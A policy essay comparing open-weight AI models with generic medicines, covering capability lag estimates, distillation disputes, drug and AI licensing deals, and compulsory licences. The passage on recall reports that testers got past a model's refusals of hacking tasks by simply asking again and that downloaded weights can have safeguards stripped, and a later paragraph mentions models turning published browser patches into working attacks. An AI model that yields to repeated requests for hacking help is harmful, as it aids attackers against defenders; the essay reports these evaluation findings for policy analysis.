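Several other studies measure how far open models lag behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open model's score on a general index and counted the days since a public closed model first reached it. In July, CAISI (2026) tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and matched it to a closed model from the previous December. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as did Epoch AI's Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

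| Measured by | Models | What the tests covered | Gap behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open model on each day, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Five fields, some tests private | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General ability | 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
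| Barry | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, on 3 December 2026 | General ability | 6 months |

The lag also rises and falls over time, which a single figure does not show. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind a month later because no better open model had followed it. AISI's equivalent figure for hacking would have been between six and ten months in August 2025, so that gap has narrowed, while Epoch AI's general gap has widened slightly from the three months it found for 2023 to 2025. The safest estimate is that a state relying on open models will be three to eight months behind, and nearer to eight on tasks for which developers cannot prepare.

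Five years passed between the first combination therapy and Cipla's offer, and several more before most patients benefited. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months. But the importing state could already buy the closed model on the day of its release, so open weights do not bring access any sooner. They give the state a model that nobody abroad can switch off, though a less capable one.

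### Where open models differ from generics

Between 1970 and 2005, an Indian firm could copy a foreign drug without anyone's consent, but an importing state can get open weights only if a developer decides to publish them. Developers change their minds. Meta had done more than any other American firm to popularise open weights, but Muse Spark, the model it released in April 2026, was available only through an API. Alibaba publishes most of the Qwen family but did not release the weights of the large Qwen3-Max. The Chinese government supports publication, but Stanford HAI sees no guarantee that it will continue to, and there have been talks in China about restricting model exports.

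An open-weight developer also has to keep paying for training, because it falls further behind every month if it stops. Cipla, by contrast, could sell nevirapine for decades with little further research once it had worked out how to make it. Open models earn little relative to the expense of training them. Mozilla estimates that they handle about a third of AI use but bring in 4 per cent of the revenue. DeepSeek was seeking $7.4 billion from investors in August 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*), and in the same month it raised its output price by a factor of between 2.3 and 4.6. Investors and the Chinese state are in effect subsidising the world's supply of open models, and importing states have no say in how long they do so.

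A generic is the same drug as the original, whereas an open model is usually equivalent to an older closed model, and no regulator certifies that equivalence. The figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro differ, at two months and eight months, because there is no agreed test of equivalence. A health ministry choosing a model has nothing like the WHO's list of approved generics, so it must either trust the developer or test the model itself.

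Once a model's weights are published, nobody can recall it the way a regulator can recall a faulty batch of tablets. AISI points out that anyone who has downloaded a model can remove its safeguards and run it where nobody can monitor it. The safeguards had little effect in AISI's own tests, where DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused a hacking task but testers got past the refusals by asking again.

### Distillation

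Open developers can narrow the gap with closed models through distillation. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, records the answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. The weaker model learns in days what would otherwise take expensive human examples or long trial and error. Firms routinely distill their own models to make small ones that cost less to run. Distilling a competitor's model is disputed, and the leading firms' terms of service forbid it.

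Distilling a model resembles taking apart a purchased pill, but the chemist recovers the exact molecule, while distillation copies only the behaviour brought out by the questions put to the model. The owner of a closed model can also close suspicious accounts and hide the model's reasoning, whereas a drug firm cannot stop a rival from buying its tablets in a pharmacy.

In February 2026 the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese firms of distilling their models. OpenAI wrote to a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to free-ride on American work. Anthropic then said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

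One response was that the accusers had built their own models on other people's writing, mostly without asking. Months earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had taken from pirate libraries. DeepSeek had already answered an older version of the charge in 2025, when the journal Nature published its R1 paper. DeepSeek said it had not intentionally trained on OpenAI's answers, but that the web pages it collected contained many texts generated by OpenAI's models.

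Distillation cannot have replaced the main stage of training, which still takes a firm's own chips and data. If each of the 16 million exchanges ran to 2,000 tokens, the three firms together would have collected 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on nearly 15 trillion, more than 400 times as many. Distillation could matter a great deal in the shorter, later stage of training, when developers teach a model to reason or use tools, because good examples for that stage are scarce.

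The Decoder, an AI news site, suggests distillation as one reason Kimi K3 does so much worse at hacking than at coding. A model trained on another model's answers may be weak in areas where the other model's owner blocks answers. If copying mattered most, tighter controls should have made the gap grow after February, but it did not clearly grow. Moonshot, one of the accused companies, released K3 in July, 95 days behind by Raschka's measure, and K3.1 Pro in November, 64 days behind. Either the controls fail to stop copying or the Chinese developers depend on American models less than their accusers suggest.

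### Who uses Chinese models abroad

Use of open models has clearly shifted toward Chinese ones worldwide. *The ATOM Report* (2026) finds that cumulative downloads of Chinese open models had passed those of American ones by August 2025 and led by more than 400 million in March 2026. By February 2026, Qwen models had 942 million downloads and Llama models had 476 million, according to UC Today's *Mozilla Report*. In August, eight of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter had open weights, and seven of those were Chinese.

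These numbers are weak evidence about importing states in particular. One automated system may download the same model thousands of times, and download totals do not measure how people use it. OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers. Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers does not list Africa among its eight regions.

Other evidence is scattered but points the same way. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people elsewhere. Most of them were probably using DeepSeek's free chatbot, which runs on the company's own machines, so they had no more control than ChatGPT users have. Engineers gain more control when they download the weights. In late 2025, Singapore's national programme switched its model for South-East Asian languages from Llama and Google's Gemma to Qwen, and Sunbird AI, a non-profit in Uganda, adapted Qwen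 to more than thirty Ugandan languages. These adaptations resemble the combination of three drugs in one pill, because the originator had little commercial reason to do the work and the holder of a copy could do it without asking.

### Whether a model some months old is good enough

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the answer to their title's question changed in the summer of 2026. They say that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, despite the excitement about it, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic so much money. In its first week, K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 at building web pages in blind comparisons, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Nolan reports that American companies have begun to look to Chinese models, although they could buy any model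 they liked. When Mozilla asked developers what stood in the way of using open models, 17 per cent said the models were not good enough, while 27 per cent named the cost of equipment and 26 per cent named worries about security, privacy or compliance.

The newsletter Interconnects argues that open models will always be catching up, because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Mozilla's own figures show that closed models still lead on some tasks. In tests of professional work, the closed model Fable 5's lead over the open model K3 was large enough to win about 63 of every 100 direct comparisons. When testers hid several facts in a very long text, one closed model found 89 per cent of them, while the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro found 41 per cent. That gap matters to a court or tax office that works with long files.

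Both sides can be right because, as with paid services, how much a model's age matters depends on the use. Mozilla found that open and closed models could both handle tasks that would take a person up to eight hours, and that neither could reliably handle tasks of more than twelve. Open models fell short only on tasks between those lengths, and that range shifts towards longer tasks over time.

Price is a fairly weak argument for open models, because closed developers sell small models too. AISI calculated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's older Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But when CAISI compared V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, a closed model of similar ability, V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests and up to 41 per cent more expensive on the other two. At its list price, Kimi K3 would cost about $32 a year for the pupil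 in the earlier example, assuming 200 tokens per question and 500 per answer, compared with $1.60 for the cheap closed model. The $32 is nearly two-thirds of what a poor country spends on the child's schooling.

A delay of a few months matters most for security. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 was well below the newest closed models on hacking tests (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders with the best closed systems can repair weaknesses before attackers can download the same ability. A government that relies on open models gets no such preparation time, because attackers can download the same models on the same day. Three months after K3, researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users into working attacks, for about $1,000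 each.

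## Licences granted by the owner

Indian firms now make the newer HIV drugs mostly under licence, so the drugs poor countries can buy depend on which firms the patent owner licenses and on what terms.

### What a drug licence contains

Lenacapavir, a drug from the American company Gilead Sciences, prevents HIV infection for six months with one round of injections. In October 2024 Gilead announced licences for six makers of generic drugs in India, Egypt and Pakistan. The contract they signed, Gilead's *Lenacapavir License Agreement* (2024), is public and has the usual parts of a drug licence.

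The territory is the list of countries where the licensee may sell, in this case 120. The field is the list of permitted uses. Licensees may sell lenacapavir for prevention and for treating patients who have already taken many other HIV drugs, but they may not combine it with another drug. A ban on combinations would have ruled out Cipla's three-in-one pill.

Gilead charges no royalty on generic lenacapavir, though many licences set one as a percentage of sales. The generic must meet the usual standard of equivalence to the original. A licensee may pass its rights only to companies in its own group, and only with Gilead's approval. A Kenyan firm that wanted to make the drug would therefore need permission from Gilead, not from an Indian licensee.

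The licence covers know-how as well as patents. A licensee had ninety days after signing to ask for Gilead's manufacturing information, which had to be enough to make the drug in commercial quantities. After that transfer, Gilead does not have to provide any further teaching. Gilead may also use any improvement that a licensee makes, free of charge.

Much of the contract protects Gilead's richer markets. Licensees must report every month what they have made and who bought it, and Gilead can audit them. They may not buy ingredients or packaging from Gilead's suppliers until the supplier confirms that it can meet Gilead's forecast needs for the next twelve months. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières objects in *Gilead’s Voluntary License on Lenacapavir* (2025) that this rule puts Gilead's supply ahead of everyone else's. It also fears that serial numbers and sales records could expose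 patients who cross borders or need to keep their treatment private.

### Seventeen months to Zambia

US regulators approved lenacapavir for HIV prevention in June 2025. Gilead's *Accelerating Global Access to Lenacapavir* reports that the company's own injections reached sub-Saharan Africa that November. Gilead sells them there at no profit, for up to three million people over three years, until generic makers can take over. US regulators tentatively approved the first generic, made by the Indian firm Dr. Reddy's, on 2 November 2026. Tentative approval means it meets American standards but can't be sold in the US while Gilead's patent lasts. ABC News' *Generic HIV prevention drug arrives in Zambia* (2026) reports that the generic reached Zambia on 25 November. The Access to Medicine Foundation's *Edging closer to lenacapavir access in low- and middle-income countries* (2025) had expected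 generics within three years of the final trial results, compared with six or more for similar medicines.

A year's supply of the generic costs $40. Gilead's price in the United States is $28,218, about 700 times as much. The $40 price comes from a separate agreement of September 2025, described in allAfrica's *U.S. FDA Approves First Generic Injectable Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention* (2026). The global health agency Unitaid and two partners gave Dr. Reddy's money, technical help and regulatory advice, and the company committed to the price in advance. The licence made the generic legal, but it did not pay for development or set the price that patients' governments would pay.

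Volumes are still small. By November 2026, 189,000 people in ten countries had received a first dose, according to Business Standard's *Hetero begins shipments of generic HIV prevention drug to 3 African nations* (2026). Hetero, another Indian licensee, is sending 300,000 vials to Zambia, Uganda and Zimbabwe, enough to protect 75,000 people for a year. About 1.3 million people worldwide catch HIV each year.

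A gap in the licensed supply could also slow the programme. People who start lenacapavir take four tablets over the first two days to bring the drug up to a protective level. *Lenacapavir* (2026), by Make Medicines Affordable, a campaign for cheaper drugs, reports that one generic maker did not plan to produce the tablets and that another was months away from seeking approval. Gilead told the campaigners that supplying generics was now up to the licensees. The tablets offer firms little profit, because each patient needs them only once and the licence does not let firms sell them as a stand-alone medicine. Clinics could therefore have cheap injections in stock in 2027 but be unable to start new patients on them.

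### Why owners agree, and whom they leave out

Gilead gives up little revenue in the 120 countries, because hardly any health service there could pay close to the American price. The generic firms bear most of the cost of making and registering their versions. Refusing a licence can also damage a company's reputation. In 2001, after protests around the world, 39 drug companies withdrew a lawsuit against South Africa over a law on cheaper medicines. Owners also know that if they refuse, a government may issue a compulsory licence, which would give them less say over the terms.

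The owner has more revenue to lose by licensing a drug in middle-income countries, where a private market and a large public health service may pay well. The licence leaves out 26 of them, including Brazil, Mexico, Argentina, Turkey, Malaysia, Algeria and China. *Broader access urged for affordable HIV drug*, an article on the news site SciDev.Net, reports that 17 excluded countries had 19 per cent of the world's new HIV cases in 2023. Four of the excluded countries, Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and Peru, hosted one of the trials that showed the drug worked.

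Two of the excluded countries, Malaysia and Colombia, have issued compulsory licences for other drugs. Their exclusion may look like punishment for those licences, but both countries also fit the commercial pattern.

Médecins Sans Frontières found no lenacapavir patent in force in ten of the 26 excluded countries, but the six licensees may be unable to supply even these because they have promised not to sell outside their territory. A voluntary licence can therefore leave an excluded country worse off, because it restricts the firms most likely to have served it.

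### How the Medicines Patent Pool works

Unitaid founded the Medicines Patent Pool in 2010 to negotiate licences with fewer of these gaps. Esteban Burrone, who worked at the pool, describes the process in *Patent Pooling in Public Health*. Each year the pool's staff and outside experts pick the medicines that matter most to patients and still have long patent protection in poorer countries. The pool then invites the owners to negotiate, and an advisory group of experts reviews the draft terms. After both sides sign, the pool publishes the licence in full and sublicenses it to several generic makers, which compete on price. Any royalties go back to the owner.

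The pool tries to get terms that Gilead's lenacapavir licence lacks. The pool's licensees can usually combine drugs in one pill, challenge the patents, and supply a country outside the licensed territory if no patent blocks the sale or if that country issues a compulsory licence. But the pool cannot force an owner to sign, and Burrone acknowledges that companies have excluded many middle-income countries because they consider them valuable markets. One compromise is to license only sales to public health services and leave the private market to the owner.

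By the end of 2025 the Medicines Patent Pool had licences for 44 products from 22 companies, and its licensees had supplied 62 billion doses. The pool's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) estimates that the products have averted 2.2 million deaths, assuming that patients would otherwise have had nothing. It estimates 62,000 deaths averted and $2.6 billion saved when the comparison is with what would probably have happened without the pool's licences. The second estimate is the better measure of the pool's effect, since owners and generic firms would have reached some deals without it.

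Independent studies also find real but limited effects. Alberto Galasso and Mark Schankerman, in *Licensing Life-Saving Drugs for Developing Countries*, found that licensing rises sharply as soon as a drug enters the pool, but sales rise much less. Firms receive rights for many countries at once and then launch in only some of them. Lucy Xiaolu Wang, in *Global Drug Diffusion and Innovation with the Medicines Patent Pool* (2022), estimated that generics' share of purchases increased by about seven percentage points.

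A pool has a further role for more complex medicines, where several companies may each own a patent that every manufacturer needs. *The public health impact of the Medicines Patent Pool* (Billette de Villemeur, Dequiedt and Versaevel, 2026, Nature Biotechnology) models this case. In the model, owners who negotiate separately each set the royalty that suits them best and ignore the sales that the others lose when the final price rises. A non-profit pool charges one royalty for all the patents and sets it as low as it can while keeping the owners' total income the same.

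Suppose that nobody would pay more than $100 for a treatment, that demand grows steadily as the price falls, and that each treatment costs $10 to make and license. If five owners negotiate separately, the price is $85. If they license through the pool, the price is $25 and five times as many patients are treated. The owners earn the same either way, because they collect a fifth of the margin on five times the sales. The buyers' benefit, the difference between the most they would have paid and what they do pay, is 25 times as large through the pool. In general, this multiple grows with the square of the number of owners.

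With one owner, both prices are $55 and the pool changes nothing. This limits how far the model applies to the pool's past, when it served as a clearinghouse for unrelated or competing products (Versaevel, Billette de Villemeur and Dequiedt, 2026). The model also assumes that every owner is willing to license and that a manufacturer needs only patent licences, and neither assumption is safe for mRNA vaccines.

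### AstraZeneca and the Serum Institute

The best-known vaccine licence of the pandemic worked quickly because the owner shared its know-how. The University of Oxford developed the vaccine and licensed it to the British-Swedish company AstraZeneca, which promised not to profit from it anywhere during the pandemic or in poorer countries afterwards. In June 2020, months before the trial results, AstraZeneca licensed the Serum Institute of India to make a billion doses for low- and middle-income countries, 400 million of them by the end of that year. Serum received the cells and the production process as well as legal permission to make the vaccine.

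Britain gave its first dose of the vaccine outside trials on 4 January 2021, and India began using Serum's version on 16 January. Ghana received the first COVAX shipment, 600,000 doses from Serum, on 24 February. No other vaccine or drug discussed so far reached importing countries so soon after producing ones.

However, Serum had about 50 million doses ready at the start of 2021 rather than 400 million. It agreed to charge COVAX no more than $3 a dose, but South Africa, buying for itself, paid $5.25 when the European Union was paying AstraZeneca about $2.16. AstraZeneca's no-profit promise did not protect South Africa, a middle-income country, from Serum's higher price. South African officials said they had been told that the Europeans paid less because they had invested in the vaccine's development.

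COVAX also relied on Serum for most of its early doses, so India's halt to vaccine exports in March 2021 cut off its main supplier. Gilead's six licensees are in three countries, which gives buyers of lenacapavir some protection if one country halts exports.

### What governments sign with AI firms

AI firms license governments to use a model, sometimes let them host one, and very rarely hand over the weights. The simplest deals are service contracts. Since September 2025 Estonia has given its older secondary school pupils ChatGPT Edu, a version of OpenAI's chatbot for education. In the United States, OpenAI offered federal agencies a year of ChatGPT for $1 each in August 2025. That is an attractive price for a trial, but agencies cannot infer from it what they will pay in the second year, when their staff have come to depend on the service. Britain's 2025 memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI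 are weaker still, because they are voluntary and not legally binding.

Through *OpenAI for Countries*, launched in May 2025, OpenAI offers to help build data centres in a partner country, adapt ChatGPT to local languages and services, and set up a fund for local start-ups. In return, the partner invests in Stargate, OpenAI's programme of giant data centres. Under a drug licence, the owner receives money only if the licensee sells something, whereas here the importing state helps pay for the originator's own expansion. Eleven countries had joined by January 2026. The arrangements range from school accounts in Estonia to data centres in Norway and the United Arab Emirates, but OpenAI keeps the model weights in every case.

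Hosted deployments run the model closer to its users. In September 2025 OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced a service for Germany's public employees, which is due to start in 2026. It is to run in German data centres on a cloud that SAP operates with Microsoft's technology. Google installs its Gemini models on machines in the customer's building, without an internet connection if the customer prefers. Singapore's government agencies were among the first to use Google's service.

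Such an installation keeps the weights secret even from the people who run the building. Google encrypts them before delivery, and the machine can decrypt them only inside a protected part of its chips, after an automatic check that it is running approved software. The customer's engineers can turn the machine off but can't copy the model. The owner's continuing control depends on whether the check relies on a server abroad, which a minister might easily overlook. If it does, the owner can end the service by switching off that server. A fully disconnected machine would go on working, but its model would become increasingly out of date.

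A few developers license their models' weights. The French firm Mistral lets companies and governments run its commercial models on their own servers, and in January 2026 the French armed forces announced an agreement to use its models on infrastructure under French control. This resembles Gilead's arrangement with its licensees, because the customer holds the technology and the contract limits how it may be used. But Mistral's models are not at the frontier, and the firms that make frontier models have shown little interest in offering similar licences.

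An executive order of July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program, through which the US government is trying to sell all parts of the AI supply chain together. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, data centres, models, security measures and applications for particular uses such as health or farming. The government can back the packages it chooses with loans, guarantees and diplomatic support. The Commerce Department collected comments from industry in late 2025 and began inviting proposals in 2026.

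For a country with no data centres this could solve several problems at once, just as the tablets for lenacapavir would be easier to get if someone were responsible for the whole regimen. But the order's stated aims are to extend American leadership and to reduce other countries' dependence on adversaries' technology. It requires each proposal to explain who will build, own and operate the data centres, and to comply with US export controls. It does not require any seller to leave the buyer with something it could run alone. An importing state would have to negotiate that itself, and buying every part from one consortium makes each part harder to replace.

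### What is left when the deal ends

If Gilead ended a generic firm's licence, the firm would lose the right to sell lenacapavir. It would keep its factory, its regulatory approvals for other drugs, and chemists who know how to make the molecule. The main patents begin to expire in 2034, though later ones could delay competition until at least 2037. Once all of these patents have expired, anyone may make the drug.

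When its contract ends, a hosted customer keeps the building, perhaps the chips, and the data and tests its own staff have built up. It does not have the weights or the right to continue using them, and there is no expiry date after which either becomes available. It may also lose its adaptations, since a model that a ministry has tuned on its own records usually runs only on the originator's platform.

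The product can also change while the contract is in force. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed its older models from ChatGPT the same day, then restored one for paying users after they complained. Anthropic promises API customers at least sixty days' notice before it retires a model, whereas drug regulators do not allow a manufacturer to replace the active ingredient in a tablet at such short notice. Sixty days is enough time to change a line of code, but a health ministry that had spent a year testing a model for use by nurses would have to start testing again.

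### A pool of patents that does not unlock a model

An importing state might hope to copy the Medicines Patent Pool by asking AI firms to pool their patents, which some already do. In April 2026 Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, IBM and the biotechnology company Genentech launched the Shared AI License Foundation, or SAIL. Scherer's *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership* (2026) reports that SAIL's nine members hold more than 33,000 patents on foundational AI and let one another use them to build and train general-purpose models. The arrangement excludes hardware and user applications. Members pay $25,000 a year and no royalties. CMS, an international law firm, notes in *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026) that smaller companies get a discount and that copyright and other rights are not included.

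A company can license the patents behind much of modern AI for $25,000 a year, but the licence does not include Claude. Anthropic, which develops some of the most capable models, accounts for 0.3 per cent of the qualifying patents, while IBM, which has no frontier model, accounts for 60.2 per cent. If patents were what kept frontier AI exclusive, IBM would be in a far stronger position than Anthropic. Companies do not usually share the rights their business depends on for so little, and the firms offering these patents have kept back their weights, training methods and data.

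SAIL has some relevance to importing states. A start-up in Nairobi that trained its own model might one day face a patent claim, and membership would protect it against some of the likely claimants. But OpenAI, Google's parent Alphabet, Nvidia and xAI had not joined by April, and the foundation was still looking for members in late May. SAIL's managers have not decided whether to admit Chinese firms. The protection is useful to developers who can already build a model, but it does not help a state that lacks the chips and know-how to do so.

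### Clauses to look for

An importing state with a small budget will not win every clause below. Escrow is the hardest to get. Under this arrangement, which is common in business software, a third party holds a copy of the product and releases it if the supplier fails or withdraws. A frontier developer will probably refuse to leave its weights with anyone, but it might accept escrow for an older model. The supplier gives up much less by agreeing to clauses on price, notice and testing, so a state should press for those first.

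| Clause | What it should secure | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Duration and notice | A binding term, with suspension only for listed reasons and after long notice | The deal is a memorandum, or the supplier may suspend service at its own discretion |
| Continuity | The right to keep running a model if the supplier leaves, through escrow or a disconnected copy | The system stops in a test when engineers cut its link to the supplier |
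| Versions | A fixed version for as long as a public service needs it, and new models within a set time of release | Staff find out about a change of model from its answers, or the hosted model is older than the public one |
| Territory and users | Use by all public bodies, and by the clinics and schools that work for them | Each new user or purpose needs the supplier's approval |
| Price | A ceiling that lasts beyond the trial period and falls with the market | The contract gives a price for the first year only |
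| Capacity | A reserved share of computing when demand is high | Service is "subject to availability", and limits tighten when a new model comes out |
| Know-how | Training for local engineers to run, adapt and repair the system | After a year, only the supplier's staff can restart it |
| Improvements | Ownership of local data, tests and adaptations in a form that works elsewhere | The ministry can't export the model it has tuned |
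| Quality | Independent tests in local languages, with a remedy if the model fails them | The only evidence is the supplier's own scores |
| Complete supply | One party answerable for every part, from chips to software permits | The model has arrived but nobody has agreed to supply something it needs to run |
| Publication | A public contract that other states can compare with their own | Officials can't say what neighbouring countries pay |

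## Compulsory licences: what a state can force an owner to hand over

Gilead left Brazil, Malaysia and 24 other countries out of its licence for lenacapavir. If Gilead holds a patent in one of these countries, the government can still authorise a generic without the company's consent by issuing a compulsory licence.

### The steps under TRIPS

Article 31 of TRIPS sets the conditions for compulsory licences. The government must judge each request on its merits. Whoever wants to use the patent must first ask the owner for a licence on reasonable commercial terms and allow a reasonable time for an answer. A government can skip this step in a national emergency or another case of extreme urgency, or when the use is public and non-commercial, as when a health service gives out a drug. It must still inform the owner.

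The licence lasts only as long as its purpose requires, and the owner can keep selling the product. The owner must receive "adequate remuneration" that reflects the economic value of the licence, and can ask a court or another independent authority to review the licence and the payment. The licensee must produce mainly for the home market.

Article 31 does not limit the reasons a state may give for issuing a compulsory licence, though drug companies and their governments have often argued as if only an emergency would justify one. The WTO's *Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health* (2001), known as the Doha Declaration, confirmed that each member state may choose its own grounds and decide for itself what counts as an emergency. It also acknowledged that the home-market rule left a gap. A country without drug factories could license a patent but had nobody to make the drug, and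 a factory abroad could not lawfully produce mainly for export.

WTO members filled the gap in August 2003 with a separate route for medicines, now Article 31bis. The importing state tells the WTO which drug it needs and how much. The exporting state then issues a licence for that quantity, and the owner receives one payment, based on the drug's value to the importing country.

Only one order has ever gone through. The Canadian firm Apotex had developed a three-in-one HIV tablet, and Canadian regulators finished reviewing it in June 2006. No country asked for it until Rwanda did in July 2007. Apotex got its licence that September, won Rwanda's public tender the following May, and shipped 14.4 million tablets in 2008 and 2009, enough to treat about 20,000 people for a year. In *Canada’s Intervention to TRIPS Council*, a statement posted by KEI, a group that campaigns on drug patents, Canada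 says its licensing procedure took just over two of the project's 42 months and concludes that the route works when a country asks for it.

Weber and Mills (2010), in *A one-time-only combination*, argue that few countries request medicines made abroad under compulsory licence because they fear retaliation from patent owners and trading partners, since a government has to announce its plan to the WTO before it receives any medicine. Canada's own explanation is that buyers had other sources by then, including international purchasing schemes. Both explanations are plausible. India's generics, many of them older than its patents on medicines, were the easiest source.

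### Thailand, Brazil and India

Thailand issued licences for seven drugs between November 2006 and January 2008: two for HIV, one for heart disease and four for cancer. The licences let the health service import generics, so Thailand did not have to make the drugs itself. *Compulsory Licenses for Cancer Drugs* (Bognar, Bychkovsky and Lopes, 2016) reports that the price of letrozole, which treats breast cancer, fell from $7.35 a pill to about 20 cents. Thailand suspended the licence for imatinib, another cancer drug, because its owner, Novartis, agreed to give the drug free to patients in the national health scheme.

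Yamabhai, Mohara and colleagues (2011) estimated in *Government use licenses in Thailand* that 84,158 more patients would get one of the seven drugs over five years, with a net benefit to the country of $132 million. Part of this is a forecast, because three of the cancer generics had not arrived when they finished collecting data. The researchers worked for the ministry that had issued the licences.

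In response to Thailand's decision, Abbott, which owned one of the HIV drugs, refused to launch several newer medicines there, and the United States moved Thailand to a more serious level of its list of countries with weak intellectual property protection. In July 2007 the United States also ended duty-free entry for Thai gold jewellery, flat-screen televisions and a type of plastic. Thai officials suspected that the licences were the reason, though nobody has shown it. American imports of the three products fell, but Yamabhai and colleagues found that Thailand's total exports kept growing and found no effect on foreign investment. A poorer country that sells one or two products to the United States might suffer more.

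According to *Evolution of Antiretroviral Drug Costs in Brazil*, Brazil was paying the patent owner, Merck, $580 a year per patient for the HIV drug efavirenz, less than Merck charged similar countries but more than generic makers asked. In May 2007, after talks with Merck failed, Brazil issued a compulsory licence. Bognar and colleagues put the saving at about $30 million a year.

India's only compulsory licence, granted in 2012, was for sorafenib, a drug for advanced liver and kidney cancer. The owner, Bayer, charged about 280,000 rupees a month (about $5,600 at the time) and supplied slightly more than 2 per cent of eligible patients. The law firm White & Case reports that the patent office let Natco, an Indian generic maker, sell the drug for no more than 8,800 rupees a month, 97 per cent less.

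Indian law allows a compulsory licence three years after a patent is granted if the owner has not met the public's reasonable needs, if the price is not reasonably affordable, or if nobody works the invention in India. The patent office found that all three grounds applied to Bayer's cancer drug. Bayer argued that a cheaper version from Cipla, which it was suing for infringement, already helped to meet the need. UNCTAD's *Bayer Corporation Vs. Union of India and Others* (2020) explains that the appeal board refused to credit Bayer with sales it was trying to stop. The board did raise Bayer's royalty from 6 to 7 per cent, which comes to at most about $12 a month per patient. India then turned down a similar request for another cancer drug, partly because the applicant had not first sought a voluntary licence, and by 2020 it had not granted a second compulsory licence.

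### The dispute over the COVID-19 waiver

In October 2020 India and South Africa proposed that WTO members suspend the TRIPS rules on patents, copyright, industrial designs and undisclosed information, which includes trade secrets, for products needed against COVID-19. This would have let governments allow copying without a licence for each product until most of the world was immune. More than 120 countries supported the idea by May 2021, when the United States backed a narrower version for vaccines. Other rich countries, notably those in the European Union, resisted.

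The decision that WTO members finally reached in June 2022 covered only vaccine patents, according to McMahon's *Intellectual Property Rights and Global Access to Health Technologies During Pandemics*. For five years, developing countries could license these patents through a simpler procedure and export as much of the output as they liked. But the vaccine shortage was already over, and the Serum Institute had halved production for lack of orders. No country is known to have made or imported a vaccine under the decision. Talks on extending it to tests and treatments ended without agreement in early 2024. Leaving out treatments mattered because many of them are small molecules, which a generic firm can make once it has legal permission.

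Those who blame intellectual property point out that few firms were allowed to make the vaccines. Sunder and Sun argue in *Intellectual Property and “The Lost Year” of COVID-19 Deaths* that governments paid for much of the development and then let the owners decide who could produce the vaccines. They cite a study in *The Lancet* which estimated that 45 per cent of COVID-19 deaths in low-income countries could have been averted in 2021 if a fifth of their people had been vaccinated. According to The Regulatory Review's *Patents and COVID-19 Vaccine Disparities*, a Canadian company offered to make 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine for Bolivia, where about 5 per cent of people had been vaccinated, but Canada refused the compulsory licence, so nobody knows whether the company would have succeeded.

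Drug companies replied that a firm with every patent right would still lack the know-how to make an mRNA vaccine. Moderna promised in October 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 vaccine patents during the pandemic, yet no outside firm supplied a copy in 2021. This is the best evidence that patents were not the only obstacle, but it is weaker than it looks because Moderna later narrowed the promise and other companies held patents on the same technology. A firm would want a binding commitment before spending a few hundred million dollars on a plant. Factories, trained staff and ingredients were also scarce, and some people did not want the vaccine or could not reach a clinic.

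Many supporters of the waiver accepted the point about know-how. Alain Alsalhani, a vaccine specialist at Médecins Sans Frontières, said that making an mRNA vaccine required a full transfer of the technology as well as the recipe. The companies concluded that a waiver would therefore be useless, whereas Sunder and Sun concluded that governments should have compelled the companies to teach others. The waiver as first proposed would have freed states from protecting trade secrets, but it would not have compelled companies to reveal them or to teach anyone.

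In a chapter of Sun and Sunder's *Reconsidering Key Theoretical and Policy Issues* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Lee sees a flaw in the patent system itself. Owners are supposed to disclose their inventions in return for patents, yet others still need a lot of private knowledge to make the products. Inventors file early, when they have only a basic version, and do not have to add what they learn while scaling up production. Some of that knowledge is skill that nobody could write down.

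### A compulsory licence for a frontier model

Suppose a middle-income country wants its hospitals to use a frontier model, but the developer refuses to provide it or charges too much. The government decides to treat the model as Thailand treated letrozole.

The first steps towards a compulsory licence are easy. TRIPS applies to patents in all fields of technology, and the government can choose its grounds for a licence. It can offer the developer a royalty and wait for a response, or can skip this step if a public health service will use the model without charge. It then has to identify the patents to license. A patent is valid only in the country that granted it, so if the developer never applied for one in the government's own country, local firms can already use the invention without a licence.

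The government must pay to use any patents, though probably not much, judging by what the SAIL patent pool charges its members. The hospitals are in the same country, so the home-market rule is not a problem. A group of small countries would have more difficulty if they wanted one member to run the model mainly for the others, because the export route covers only pharmaceutical products.

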